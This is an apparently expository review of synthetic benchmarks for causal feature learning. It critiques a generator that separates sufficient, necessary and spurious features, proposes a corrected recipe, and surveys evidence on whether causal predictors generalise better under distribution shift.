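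*Seeking the Necessary and Sufficient Causal Features in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapts the generator to examples with two inputs, such as a video's pictures and sound. It keeps the rules for the label and the four features but writes each feature seven times, with three copies in both inputs, two in the first only and two in the second only. The printed mixing formula multiplies a term that is 0 unless t is above a threshold α by a term that is 0 unless t is below −α. Since α is positive, no t meets both conditions, and every input would be all zeros. The paper's networks did learn about the features, so the code must differ from the printed formula.

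In *Seeking Necessary and Sufficient Information from Multimodal Medical Data* (March 2026), Chen, Bao and colleagues reused the same rules with 15 copies of each feature. They replaced the mixing formula with tanh, which always increases with t, so different values of t give different outputs.

### Scoring by distance correlation

To find out which features a trained network has learned, Yang and colleagues calculate the *distance correlation* between its representation and each of the four features. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, introduced this measure for pairs of variables that may each consist of several numbers. It is high when examples that lie far apart in one variable also tend to lie far apart in the other. The calculation has four steps:

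1. Measure the distance between every two examples in the representation, and separately in the feature. This gives two tables of distances.
2. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole table.
3. Multiply the matching entries of the two tables and average the products. Call the result V²(X,Y). Do the same with each table and itself to get V²(X) and V²(Y).
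4. Divide V²(X,Y) by the square root of V²(X) × V²(Y), and take the square root of the result.

Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y = X². X determines Y, but their ordinary correlation is 0. Step 3 gives V²(X,Y) = 8/81, V²(X) = 40/81 and V²(Y) = 16/81, so the distance correlation is the square root of 8/√(40 × 16), or about 0.56. Székely and colleagues proved that distance correlation always lies between 0 and 1 and that, for whole distributions with finite average distances, it is 0 only if the variables are independent. In a finite sample, it is usually somewhat above 0 even for independent variables.

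Yang et al. and Chen et al. (2024) cite a different source for the measure, a 1995 paper by Terry Jones and Stephanie Forrest. That paper is about *fitness distance correlation*, which estimates how hard a problem is for a genetic algorithm. It doesn't compare representations with features, so the citation is probably a mistake.

Distance correlation is a poor guide to what a network has left out, because the features in this dataset are so similar. For two yes-or-no variables, it equals the ordinary correlation without its sign. For sn and sf, that is

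(0.5 − 0.5 × 0.55) / (0.5 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) ≈ 0.90

The value for sn and nc is the same. A representation that stored sn perfectly and nothing else would therefore still score about 0.90 for both sf and nc.

A network can have a positive score for sp without relying on a spurious correlation. When s = 0, sp is noise with no link to the label, yet the representations that Chen and colleagues trained in 2024 had distance correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 with sp. The network computes its representation from an input that contains sp, so some of the noise can remain in the representation without helping the prediction.

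### The swapped names

Only four of the eight combinations of sn, sf and nc can occur:

| sn | sf | nc | Share of examples | Share of examples with y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 45% | 38.25% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5% | 4.25% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.75% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 45% | 6.75% |

The last column is the share in the column before it multiplied by 0.85 when sn = 1 and by 0.15 when sn = 0. The frequencies for sf and nc follow from the table:

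- P(y=1 | sf=1) = (38.25 + 4.25 + 0.75) / 55 = 0.786
- P(y=0 | sf=0) = (45 − 6.75) / 45 = 0.85
- P(y=1 | nc=1) = 38.25 / 45 = 0.85
- P(y=0 | nc=0) = (55 − 4.25 − 0.75 − 6.75) / 55 = 0.786

Yang and colleagues rely on the formulas for PNS that assume exogeneity and monotonicity. For sf, these give a PNS of 0.786 − 0.15 = 0.636, a PN of 0.636/0.786 = 0.809 and a PS of 0.636/0.85 = 0.749. For nc, the PNS is the same but the other two values change places:

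| Feature | Intended kind | PN by formula | PS by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| sn | Sufficient and necessary | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| sf | Sufficient but unnecessary | 0.809 | 0.749 |
| nc | Necessary but insufficient | 0.749 | 0.809 |

The feature with "sufficient" in its name is therefore more necessary and less sufficient than the feature with "necessary" in its name.

This contradicts the definitions in the same appendix. Yang and colleagues state that y should be 1 as often with sf = 1 as with sn = 1, and that y should be 0 less often with sf = 0 than with sn = 0. In fact, y is 1 less often with sf = 1 (0.786 against 0.85) and 0 as often with sf = 0 (0.85 in both cases). Their two statements about nc are wrong in the opposite way, so exchanging the names sf and nc would make all four statements true.

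The mistake probably comes from letting the wrong variable occur in extra cases. Under the rule Y = A or B, A is sufficient but unnecessary because the *label* can occur without A. In the generator, sf is sometimes 1 when sn is 0, but sn never occurs without sf, so sf is necessary but insufficient for sn. Similarly, nc never occurs without sn but is absent from 10% of the cases where sn is present, so it is sufficient but unnecessary.

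The names are also wrong by the everyday definition in Yang's slides, where the result will happen if a sufficient cause is present. The 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues gives the example of a visible line on a chest X-ray, which confirms a collapsed lung but may be missing in early cases. In the generator, nc behaves like this line.

Yang and colleagues link to a public code repository called CaSN. Yang's slides contain no correction to the generator. Yang also co-wrote both papers by Chen and colleagues, which repeat the rules for sf and nc under the same names.

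The two features would be hard to tell apart even with the right names, because a PN of 0.81 and a PS of 0.75 are nearly equal. Replacing coin(0.1) with coin(0.5) in the rule for sf would widen the gap, giving a PN of 0.76 and a PS of 0.55.

### Noise that reverses the effect of a feature

Separately, the XOR in the rule for y violates monotonicity, which the formulas assume. Adding sn adds the label in the 85% of examples where the label equals sn, but removes it in the other 15%, where the label is the opposite of sn.

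We can calculate the true values from the program. In 85% of examples, y responds to sn in the usual direction, so the true PNS of sn is 0.85, but the formula gives 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. The true PN is 1, because an example with sn = 1 and y = 1 was not flipped and would have y = 0 if sn were 0. The true PS is 1 for the same reason, but the formulas give 0.82 for both PN and PS.

A different kind of noise would satisfy monotonicity and produce the same data. Suppose the program ignores sn in 30% of examples and sets the label by a fair coin toss instead. The label then matches sn in 70% of examples by rule and in another 15% by chance, for a total of 85% again. No example loses its label when we add sn, and the PNS of sn is now exactly 0.70. Even unlimited output would not distinguish the two programs, so whoever writes a generator has to choose its noise deliberately and state how it works.

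### Features with no effect on the label

The program computes y from sn and the random flip alone. In the causal graph, sn has arrows to y, sf, nc and sp, and none of the last three has an arrow to y. If we set sf, nc or sp to 0 in every example and run the rest of the program unchanged, every label stays the same. These three features therefore have a true PN and PS of 0, so the dataset contains one sufficient and necessary cause, sn, and three spurious features.

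Yang and colleagues nevertheless count sf and nc as causes, on the basis of a lemma in their appendix (Lemma B.1). They treat sf as a function of sn and apply a functional intervention. To "set" sf to 1, they draw a new value of sn from the examples in which sf = 1, and then draw a label for that sn. Of those examples, 0.5/0.55 = 90.9% have sn = 1, so the label is 1 with probability

0.909 × 0.85 + 0.091 × 0.15 = 0.786

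This equals the observed frequency P(y=1 | sf=1), so Yang and colleagues conclude that sf is exogenous. But the interventional and observed frequencies agree only because the procedure draws a new example, which changes sn along with sf, and sn changes the label. A proxy can therefore be mistaken for a cause, as with grass and dogs.

By the same logic, the lemma would also make the spurious feature a cause, and a better one than either of the features that Yang and colleagues call causal. The program makes sp from sn and some noise, just as it makes sf from sn and a coin toss, so we can "set" sp by drawing a new sn that fits it. Suppose s = 0.7, the noise is independent across the five dimensions, and we call sp "high" when the average of its five values is above 0.35. The label is then 1 in 84.7% of examples with a high sp and in 15.3% of the others. The formula gives sp a PNS of 0.69, compared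 with 0.64 for sf and nc.

Each of sf and nc includes a coin toss unrelated to sn or the label, so neither is a fixed function of sn. This counts against defending the lemma by treating them as partial descriptions of sn, as "has a dog's face" describes part of a photograph. The program also determines the label before it makes the input, so editing the 20 input numbers can't change y.

### Which feature predicts best

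A generator can be a good test of shortcut learning only if its spurious feature predicts the label well enough for a model to rely on it, so the features' accuracy as predictors matters too. The value of sn matches the label in 85% of examples. The value of sf matches it in 43.25% + 38.25% = 81.5% of examples, and the value of nc also matches it in 81.5%.

The accuracy of sp depends on whether its five dimensions have separate noise or share one noise value, which the formula doesn't specify. If the noise is separate, averaging the dimensions cancels most of it, and with s = 0.7 the average identifies sn in 99.5% of examples. If the noise is shared, averaging doesn't help and the figure is 87.8%. The accuracy for y is lower because the program flips 15% of labels. With separate noise, it is 0.995 × 0.85 + 0.005 × 0.15 = 0.847.

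| Predictor | Accuracy for y |
|---|---|
| sn | 85% |
| sf | 81.5% |
| nc | 81.5% |
| sp, s = 0.7, separate noise | 84.7% |
| sp, s = 0.7, shared noise | 76.5% |
| sp, s = 0.1, separate noise | 53.5% |
| sp, s = 0.1, shared noise | 51.6% |

At s = 0.7, the spurious feature predicts almost as well as sn and better than sf and nc if the noise is separate, but it is the weakest of the four if the noise is shared. Chen and colleagues' versions generate a single value of the spurious feature and copy it, so their noise is shared.

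The feature sp does not improve on sn in either case. Given sn, the other three features add no information about the label, so a network that can read sn from the input does not need them. Yang and colleagues also keep s the same in training and evaluation. A network that relied on sp would therefore do as well on the evaluation examples as in training, and its accuracy would not show that the link between sp and the label might break.

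### A sounder recipe

A better design keeps the features simple and varies the rule for the label. A label can't have both a strictly sufficient cause and a strictly necessary one that vary independently, so each kind needs a label of its own. The following recipe gives three datasets with the same two causal features:

1. Toss two independent fair coins for the features A and B.
2. Compute the label by one of three rules: "A", "A or B", or "A and B".
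3. In 20% of examples, chosen without regard to A and B, replace the label with the toss of another fair coin. This respects monotonicity.
4. Make a marker Z that copies the finished label correctly in 95% of training examples. In the test data, lower this share to 50% to remove the link or to 5% to reverse it.
5. Write A, B and Z into the input with the same number of copies, the same scale and the same amount of noise, and mix them with a function that loses no information, such as tanh.

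The 20% of random labels lower PN and PS a little, but the kinds remain far apart:

| Feature and rule | Kind | PN | PS | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rule "A" | SN | 0.89 | 0.89 | 90% |
| A, rule "A or B" | SF | 0.44 | 0.80 | 70% |
| A, rule "A and B" | NC | 0.80 | 0.44 | 70% |
| Z in training, any rule | SP | 0 | 0 | 95% |

A model can get higher accuracy from the marker alone (95%) than from A and B together (at most 90%, because half of the random labels disagree with the rule). But a model that follows the marker will get only 5% of the test labels right when its link to the label is reversed. Under the rule "A", B serves as a control, since it neither affects nor predicts the label.

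The programmer can verify each feature's kind without a formula. For each example, the program stores its coin tosses, changes A, and recomputes the label with the same tosses. Counting the changes gives PN and PS. In the generator of Yang and colleagues, this check would have shown that changing sf or nc never changes the label. The check also works on trained models, where we change A, B or Z in the program, recompute the input, and see whether the model's prediction changes. Unlike distance correlation, this shows which features the model uses.

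Every combination of A, B and Z should also occur. Wang and Jordan point out that if a spurious feature and a real cause always appeared together, their training method would capture neither. In the recipe, the rarest of the eight combinations makes up 3.5% of the training examples, or about 700 out of 20,000.

Balancing the labels after generating the data can make the formula for PN give the wrong value. For example, without the random labels, the rule "A or B" gives the label to 75% of examples. Randomly discarding two thirds of the examples with the label balances the dataset, but B is then present in half of the remaining examples with A and in only a quarter of those without it. A and B are no longer independent, so exogeneity fails, and the formula gives A a PN of 0.75, although the true value is still 0.5. Changing how often A and B occur is a safer way to balance the labels. If each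 is present in 29.3% of examples, "A or B" is true in half of them, and A has a PN of about 0.71. For "A and B", each must be present in 70.7% of examples to balance the labels.

### Coloured digits, planted backgrounds and other designs

Most published designs contain a real cause and a marker but don't try to separate sufficient causes from necessary ones. A common example is the set of coloured handwritten digits that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced with invariant risk minimization. They label each digit by whether it is in the group 0–4 or 5–9, then flip the label in 25% of examples. They colour the digits red or green so that colour agrees with the resulting label in 90% of examples in one training environment, 80% in another and 10% in the test environment. Shape predicts the label with 75% accuracy in every environment, so a model that relies on colour does better in training but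 is right only 10% of the time in the test environment.

Apart from the noise, the digit's group is a sufficient and necessary cause of the label, and colour is spurious. The random flips violate monotonicity, as they do in the generator of Yang and colleagues. The formula for PNS assumes monotonicity, so it gives 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for the group, whereas the true value is 0.75.

The digits also contain the other two kinds, although the design doesn't use them. The following values ignore the flips and assume that the ten digits are equally common and that changing a feature means drawing another digit at random. "Is a 7" is sufficient for the group 5–9, but its PN is only 5/9 because five of the nine other digits belong to the lower group. "Is not a 0" is necessary for the group 5–9 and has a PS of 5/9.

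A planted background can serve as the spurious feature, as colour can, while the object determines the label. Bersch and colleagues cut out objects and pasted them onto new scenes, and *Spawrious* uses generated pictures of dog breeds in chosen landscapes. Researchers can also select real photographs by background. SpuCoAnimals, which Yang and colleagues use for another test, does this with land birds, water birds, small dogs and big dogs from ImageNet. Pasting gives the most control, because the same object can appear on every background. Selection may bring in other differences, since a duck on grass may stand differently from a duck on water. In all of these datasets, the parts of the object may be sufficient, necessary or neither, but nobody has set their PN and PS.

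Sreekumar and Boddeti used a different causal direction for their experiments on task difficulty. Their generators start from two binary variables, A and B. A influences B, both shape the input, and the model has to predict both from the input. In CIRCLES, the input is a point in one of four round clusters, with A determining one coordinate and B the other. In WINDMILL, A and B are entangled, and a setting controls how complicated the boundary for A is. Because B is an effect of A, a model that predicts A from traces of B in the input is using a spurious feature.

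To break this link, Sreekumar and Boddeti include examples in which the program sets B without regard to A. On these examples, the features a model learns for A and B should be independent. Sreekumar and Boddeti measure the dependence between these features and divide it by the average dependence after randomly shuffling the examples. A ratio near 1 means that the features are about as dependent as they would be by chance. This shuffled baseline would also make distance correlations easier to interpret, since it shows how high the score is when there is no link.

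In Wang and Jordan's simulation with five correlated pixels, the label is the image's brightness, a real number equal to 0.5 × X₁ + X₂ plus noise. X₁ and X₂ are therefore causes, and the other three pixels are only correlated with them. The representation they evaluate has two features, X₂ and 0.5 × X₁ + X₄, and the second mixes a cause with a spurious pixel. The design can test whether a method separates causes from correlated pixels, but not whether it separates sufficient causes from necessary ones, because any change to X₁ or X₂ changes the brightness.

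| Design | SN | SF | NC | SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator of Yang and colleagues | sn | None | None | sf, nc and sp |
| Recipe with three labels | A, rule "A" | A and B, rule "A or B" | A and B, rule "A and B" | Z |
| Coloured digits | Group of the digit | "Is a 7" | "Is not a 0" | Colour |
| Planted backgrounds | The object | Not controlled | Not controlled | Background |
| CIRCLES and WINDMILL, predicting A | None, as the label causes the input | None | None | Traces of B |

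The three-label recipe could also use coloured digits. Each picture would show two digits side by side. A would be true when the left digit is 5 or higher, and B would be true when the right digit is 5 or higher. The label would follow one of the three rules, and the colour of the whole picture would be the marker.

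## What happens to each kind of feature when the data change

A calculation with the features A and B shows that a necessary but insufficient cause and a sufficient but unnecessary cause can both be accurate in training, and that either can fail when the data change. Yang and colleagues argue instead that the first kind is stable when the data change but may be too inaccurate, while the second fits the training data well but may fail in a new environment. If a feature's kind did determine how it behaves in new data, we could choose robust features by estimating PN and PS.

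### Both kinds of partial cause can fail

Suppose a model's only input is A, and it predicts the label whenever A is present. As before, A is present in half of the examples, and B is independent of A and present in a fraction b. If the label follows the rule "A or B", the model is wrong on the b/2 of examples that have B without A. If the rule is "A and B", it is wrong on the (1 − b)/2 that have A without B.

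The table compares two changes. In the first, B becomes more common under "A or B" (b rises from 0.1 to 0.9) and rarer under "A and B" (b falls from 0.9 to 0.1). In the second, the marker Z matches the label in only 10% of examples, down from 90% in training.

| Model predicts from | Kind | Accuracy in training | After B changes | After Z's link reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, when Y = A | SN | 100% | 100% | 100% |
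| A, when Y = A or B | SF | 95% | 55% | 95% |
| A, when Y = A and B | NC | 95% | 55% | 95% |
| Z | SP | 90% | 90% | 10% |

The sufficient cause and the necessary cause have the same accuracy in every column, so they are equally stable, but they differ in which predictions go wrong. A strictly sufficient cause's positive predictions stay correct, while the share of its negative predictions that are correct falls from 90% to 10%. The reverse is true of a strictly necessary cause. Someone who acts only on positive predictions could therefore keep using a sufficient cause after such a change, but not a necessary one.

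The rule that produces the label did not change in this example. The model fails because it has no access to B, and a model that used both features would be right in every example for any value of b. After the change under "A or B", 95% of examples have the label, so a model that always predicted the label would be 40 percentage points more accurate than the model that uses A, a true cause.

If only the frequency of A changes, P(Y | A) stays the same for every exogenous cause. Accuracy can still change, because the model makes errors only when A is absent under "A or B", and only when A is present under "A and B". Under "A or B" with b = 0.1, accuracy falls from 95% to 91% if A becomes rare (10% of examples) and rises to 99% if A becomes common (90%). Under "A and B" with b = 0.9, it rises from 95% to 99% if A becomes rare and falls to 91% if A becomes common.

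Even a feature with a high PNS, which looks almost like a sufficient and necessary cause in the training data, can become a poor predictor when the data change. When A is exogenous, never removes the label, and is present in half of the examples, the accuracy of predicting Y from A is (1 + PNS)/2. Under both partial rules, the change in B lowers the PNS from 0.9 to 0.1, so the accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.55.

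The cat pictures follow the same pattern. Yang and colleagues imagine training photographs in which every cat's feet are visible, then new ones in which some cats' feet are hidden, which is a rise in b under the "or" rule. Pointy ears can fail in the same way. If the training animals are cats and floppy-eared dogs, pointy ears predict "cat" perfectly until the data include foxes. Yang and colleagues call pointy ears "not a stable feature" because foxes have them too, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that necessary causes are stable. Their claim would hold if the training data already contained foxes but no cats with hidden feet, because pointy ears would then be inaccurate from the start and cat feet would fail only when cats with hidden feet appeared.

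A model can also fail when causes that occurred together in training later separate. If B always equals A in training, a model that predicts from A is always right, whether the true rule is "A", "A or B", "A and B" or "B". If A and B then become independent and each is present half the time, the model's accuracy stays at 100% under "A", falls to 75% under "A or B" and "A and B", and falls to 50% under "B", where A is spurious.

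### When a spurious feature helps

Z keeps its 90% accuracy when B changes, because the process that copies the label into Z stays the same. The spurious feature then predicts the label far better than either partial cause does.

According to a theorem by Fokoué, a predictor that uses any spurious feature has a higher error in the worst environment than one that uses only causes. But the proof assumes that a feature whose relation to the label is the same in every environment must be a cause. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* Doctors want to predict skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. One symptom looks different on different skin, but a second may look the same. If it does, a model that uses the causes and the second symptom is as stable as one that uses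 only the causes, and probably more accurate.

A spurious feature can be worth using even when its link to the label weakens. For example, suppose the rule is "A or B" with b = 0.5, and a model predicts the label if A or Z is present. The model is always right when A is present, so its accuracy depends on how well Z predicts the label in the half of the examples where A is absent.

| Share of examples in which Z matches the label | Accuracy with A and Z | Accuracy with A alone |
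|---|---|---|
| 90% (training) | 95% | 75% |
| 70% | 85% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 55% | 75% |

Here Z helps as long as it matches the label more than half the time. Its value depends on how much the visible causes leave unexplained. With b = 0.2, A alone predicts the label correctly in 90% of examples, and Z has to match the label more than 80% of the time to improve on that. If A determined the label completely, using Z could only make predictions worse.

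A model can lose much of its accuracy when the link between a spurious feature and the outcome disappears. Vlontzos and colleagues describe a model that predicts hospital readmission with 88% accuracy at its own hospital but 62% at a partner hospital. The model relied on the day of the week because the first hospital's weekend triage concentrated severe cases. The partner hospital had a different triage policy.

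A spurious feature can also make a model more robust if it is a proxy for a cause missing from the model's inputs. Suppose W copies B in 95% of examples. W is spurious because changing it would not change the label. Under "A or B", a model that predicts the label when A or W is present is 97.5% accurate for every value of b, while the accuracy of a model that uses only A falls from 95% to 55%. Discarding W because it is not a cause would remove the model's only information about B, the cause that has changed.

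If the link between a spurious feature and the label changes, a model may be able to learn the new link. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) proposes doing this with unlabelled examples from the new environment. The model uses the stable features to give these examples provisional labels, known as *pseudo-labels*, and then uses the pseudo-labels to re-estimate what the spurious features indicate.

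The "or" rule gives a simple example of the method. Suppose the new environment's examples are unlabelled, and Z matches the label in only 10% of them, equally often for both labels. Every example with A has the label, so we can check how often Z appears in those examples. It appears in 10% of them, which shows that its link to the label has reversed. The model can now treat the absence of Z as a sign of the label, which raises its accuracy from 55% back to 95%.

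This works only if A and Z are independent given the label, which Eastwood and colleagues assume for stable and unstable features. Suppose instead that Z reverses only in examples with A and still matches the label 90% of the time in the others. We would again infer a reversal from the examples with A. Correcting the model for it would lower accuracy from 95% to 55%, although the original model needed no correction.

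Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to classifying graphs (networks of nodes and edges) in *Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution*. They point out that some labels have no feature that is both sufficient and necessary. In their example, some graphs contain a house shape and others a grid, and any stable pattern that all the grids share also appears in houses. They therefore combine a classifier based on stable patterns with a second one fitted to the new environment using pseudo-labels.

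The advantage of re-estimation is less certain on real data. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) report that ordinary training remained competitive with the method of Eastwood and colleagues on a medical dataset not constructed for the problem.

### Causal features against all features

In theory, a model that uses all the direct causes of a label has the lowest worst-case error of any model over all possible interventions on the features, however large. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether this helps in practice on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks, using tables of data about health, employment, education, benefits and politics. Each task has at least one environment for training and another for testing. For example, one task is to predict who votes in US presidential elections, with the South held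 out for testing.

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by consulting published research and, for the intensive-care data, a medical practitioner:

- *Causal* features almost certainly affect the label, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- *Arguably causal* features include all of these, plus features that may affect the label or that may both affect it and be affected by it.
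- *Anti-causal* features are almost certainly effects of the label.

For diabetes, the four causal features are education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Weight, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change how people live. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal, because diabetes makes them more likely.

The main comparison included about 42,000 models. In all 16 tasks, models trained on every available feature had the best accuracy, within statistical error, in both the training environment and the new one. Models trained on the arguably causal features also beat those trained on the smaller set of causal features in all 16 tasks. In seven tasks, models trained on only the causal features did little more than predict the more common label.

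A less accurate model might still be more stable, so Nastl and Hardt also measured how much accuracy each model lost in the new environment. Models using all features lost significantly less than models using causal features in seven tasks. The models using causal features lost less in only one task, hospital mortality, and only because they predicted that every patient would survive.

The most surprising result was that adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks that had anti-causal features. Models that used only anti-causal features did no better than a constant prediction in the training environment, and in two of these tasks they did extremely badly in the new one. A weak predictor can still help a model that already has other information, as Z does when A leaves half of the examples undecided.

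Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that these results don't contradict the guarantee. The guarantee applies only if the model's inputs include every direct cause and the label's mechanism stays the same. It also concerns the worst possible environment, whereas each task tests one existing environment.

### Mislabelled causes, missing causes and mild shifts

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the features Nastl and Hardt called causal may not be causal. They re-examined plots of how much each feature's relation to the label differs between environments. Many of the features with the largest differences had been classified as causal, such as race and place of birth in the task of predicting income, while many classified as non-causal showed little difference. They infer that either the classification was wrong or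 unmeasured variables affect both the features and the label.

A third possibility is that the features were sorted correctly, but another cause became more or less common. Under the "or" rule, A is a true cause and has no common cause with the label, but P(Y=1 | A=0) still rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when P(B=1) does.

The public health insurance task may be a case of this. Its environments are people with and without a disability. In the United States, certain disabilities qualify a person for public insurance, and a model trained only on people without disabilities has no examples of people who qualify this way. Age, vision difficulty and cognitive difficulty are among the supposed causes whose relation to the label changed most. All three could still be real causes, because the two environments differ in disability.

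Nastl and Hardt also checked for errors in how they had sorted the features. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks. Almost no subset significantly outperformed the full set. These checks make a single sorting mistake an unlikely explanation, but they can't rule out several at once, because a table with 25 features has more than 33 million subsets.

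The exceptions all came from the task of predicting whether students answer questions correctly in an online learning tool. Accuracy in new schools improved when the model was not given the skill a question tested, even though the skill is one of the clearest causes in the study. Nastl and Hardt do not explain this. One possible reason is that a skill's difficulty depends on whether the school has already taught it, which would be an omitted cause that differs between schools.

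Missing causes explain more of the results than mislabelled ones do. The causal sets were often tiny. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt chose 5 of 7,491 features, mainly age, sex, ethnicity and body measurements, so the model had no information about why the patient was in hospital.

Reddy and colleagues compared the same three feature sets on datasets from TableShift, the benchmark that supplied most of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. The table shows average accuracy in the new environments. XGBoost combines many decision trees, and the neural network is a standard one. Group DRO minimises the error of the worst-off group, and VREx penalises differences in error between environments.

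| Training method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Moving from the causal set to the arguably causal set raised accuracy with every method, by 6.8 points for XGBoost. Adding the remaining features changed accuracy little and lowered it slightly for three of the five methods. Most of the benefit of "all features" therefore came from features that are plausibly causes. The comparison doesn't fully separate causes from other features, because some arguably causal features are also effects of the label and others are only proxies. Nastl and Hardt describe the vital signs in the intensive-care tasks, for example, as proxies for the patient's health. Even so, there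 is little evidence here that clearly non-causal features made the difference.

Reddy and colleagues favour a version of this explanation in which a hidden variable affects both the features and the label and differs between environments. In their simulation, the label rises with a feature X inside every environment but falls with X when all the data are pooled, because the hidden variable lowers the label in environments where X is high. Ordinary regression and the methods designed for new environments both learned the wrong direction. Giving the model the mean, spread and quantiles of X in each environment restored the right direction, and adding a proxy for the hidden variable improved the predictions further.

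Their evidence that real datasets have this structure is weaker. They estimate how much information the environment gives about the label once the features are known, and report values between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of eight datasets. A yes-or-no label contains at most one bit of information, so these values are impossible. Even correct estimates would not distinguish a hidden common cause from an independent omitted cause such as B, which also changes the relation between features and label.

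The remaining explanation is that the environments were too similar for spurious features to hurt predictions. Nastl and Hardt simulated data with known causes, effects and spurious features, and shifted one group of variables at a time by increasing amounts. The model with all features did best except when the effects of the label shifted strongly, in which case the causal model did better.

Machlanski and colleagues ran a similar test with one formula:

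y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

They call x the causal feature and r the non-causal features, and they train with s = 1. The model with all features performs better when s is also 1 in the test data, but the model with x alone performs better when s is −1. However, the formula computes y from r, so r is a cause of y by the usual definition, and setting s to −1 reverses its effect. The experiment therefore shows the danger of relying on an unstable relation with y, which both causes and spurious features can have.

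The formula also shows how much the link must weaken before the model with x alone becomes more accurate than the full model. If x and r are independent and centred on zero, the extra squared error is proportional to (1 − s)² for the full model and to s² for the model with x alone. These are equal at s = 1/2, so the smaller model has the lower error once the link has lost more than half of its strength, well before it reverses.

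Nastl and Hardt suggest another reason why using all features might work best: if the environments contain the same kinds of example in different proportions, the best possible classifier for one is also the best for the others. This is true if the proportions depend only on the features, because P(Y | features) is then the same everywhere, but not if they also depend on the label. For example, each environment of the coloured digits contains every combination of shape, colour and label, but the best classifier for the training data relies on colour, which fails in the test data.

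The evidence supports both missing causes and mild shifts, and the two can occur together. Spurious features can add more when a model lacks important causes, and using them does little harm when the environments are similar. Mislabelled causes may also have contributed, but a changing relation to the label is not enough to identify them.

### Invariance methods against ordinary training

Methods such as invariant risk minimization are meant to find the stable features automatically, but careful comparisons have mostly found no advantage over ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods on image datasets under realistic conditions and found that none systematically outperformed it.

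Nastl and Hardt reached the same conclusion for tabular data. Eight of their tasks had enough training environments to apply five causal methods, including invariant risk minimization. None of these methods improved on ordinary training with the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks. Algorithms that search for causes did no better. Nastl and Hardt tried invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it found causes in only one. Another algorithm, PC, classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly a result.

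Reddy and colleagues report even less favourable results. With all features, invariant risk minimization scored 12 points below XGBoost in new environments, and VREx scored 14 points below it. These gaps are hard to interpret, partly because the scores are averages over five random choices of training settings rather than results from the best ones, which may lower the scores of methods that need careful tuning. XGBoost is also a different type of model, and it often does well on tabular data. The ordinary neural network is a fairer comparison, but it still scored 8 points above invariant risk minimization.

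*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested invariance methods on medical data with artificial correlations. The methods clearly outperformed ordinary training only when the correlation was very strong and then reversed. In those cases, the ordinary model relied entirely on the correlation and did worse than chance after the reversal. The invariance methods were still much less accurate than a model trained on data without the artificial correlation.

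The choice of score also affects how methods compare. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) introduces a method that was only competitive with its rivals on average across environments but beat all of them in the worst environment. Causal theory predicts a benefit in the worst case, which an average can hide.

Many benchmarks never create the conditions in which the methods could help. *Spawrious* gives the example of a satellite-image benchmark whose test images come from later years. They differ from the training images, but nobody has reversed the correlations a model could have learned. Salaudeen et al. (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argue that a benchmark can test for causal features only if the spurious correlations reverse or become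 much weaker in the test data. To identify such benchmarks, they suggest checking whether the models that are most accurate in the training environment are also the most accurate in the new one. This pattern, known as *accuracy on the line*, appears in many datasets, but they found no such strong relationship where the spurious correlations reverse.

This criticism explains the disappointing scores but doesn't show that the methods work. If most real changes are mild, as Nastl and Hardt's tasks suggest, then ordinary training is a reasonable default, and a benchmark with reversed correlations represents an unusual situation. Some real changes are severe, however, as when the pneumonia detector was used on scans from new hospitals. The methods also differ in the shifts under which they can detect spurious features. Vlontzos and colleagues prove that invariant risk minimization succeeds under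 some patterns of shift where their own sensitivity ratio fails, and that the reverse is true under others.

Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why invariant models often underperform. The training environments may not vary enough to identify the stable features, and the stable features may predict poorly even when we know what they are. Kostin and colleagues study the case where we also have a few labelled examples from the new environment. We list every set of features that might be stable, train one model on each set with the plentiful old data, and use the new examples to choose among the models. In the skin cancer example, one model would use only the causes and another would add the symptom that may have changed.

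The procedure first discards any model whose predictions differ too much from those of a model trained only on the new examples. If none remains, it returns the model trained on the new examples, so a bad list of candidate models does little harm. Otherwise, it combines the remaining models and repeatedly removes those that lie too far from the combination.

For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove when this can succeed. Let Δ be the smallest gap in error between the best candidate and any other. The number of new labelled examples must be at least roughly the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by Δ. Halving the gap doubles the number of examples needed, whereas adding more candidates increases it only slightly. Below that number, no algorithm can reliably use the list, even with unlimited old data. A few examples are enough after a large shift, because it creates large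 gaps between the candidates, but many are needed after a mild shift, when the candidates perform almost equally well.

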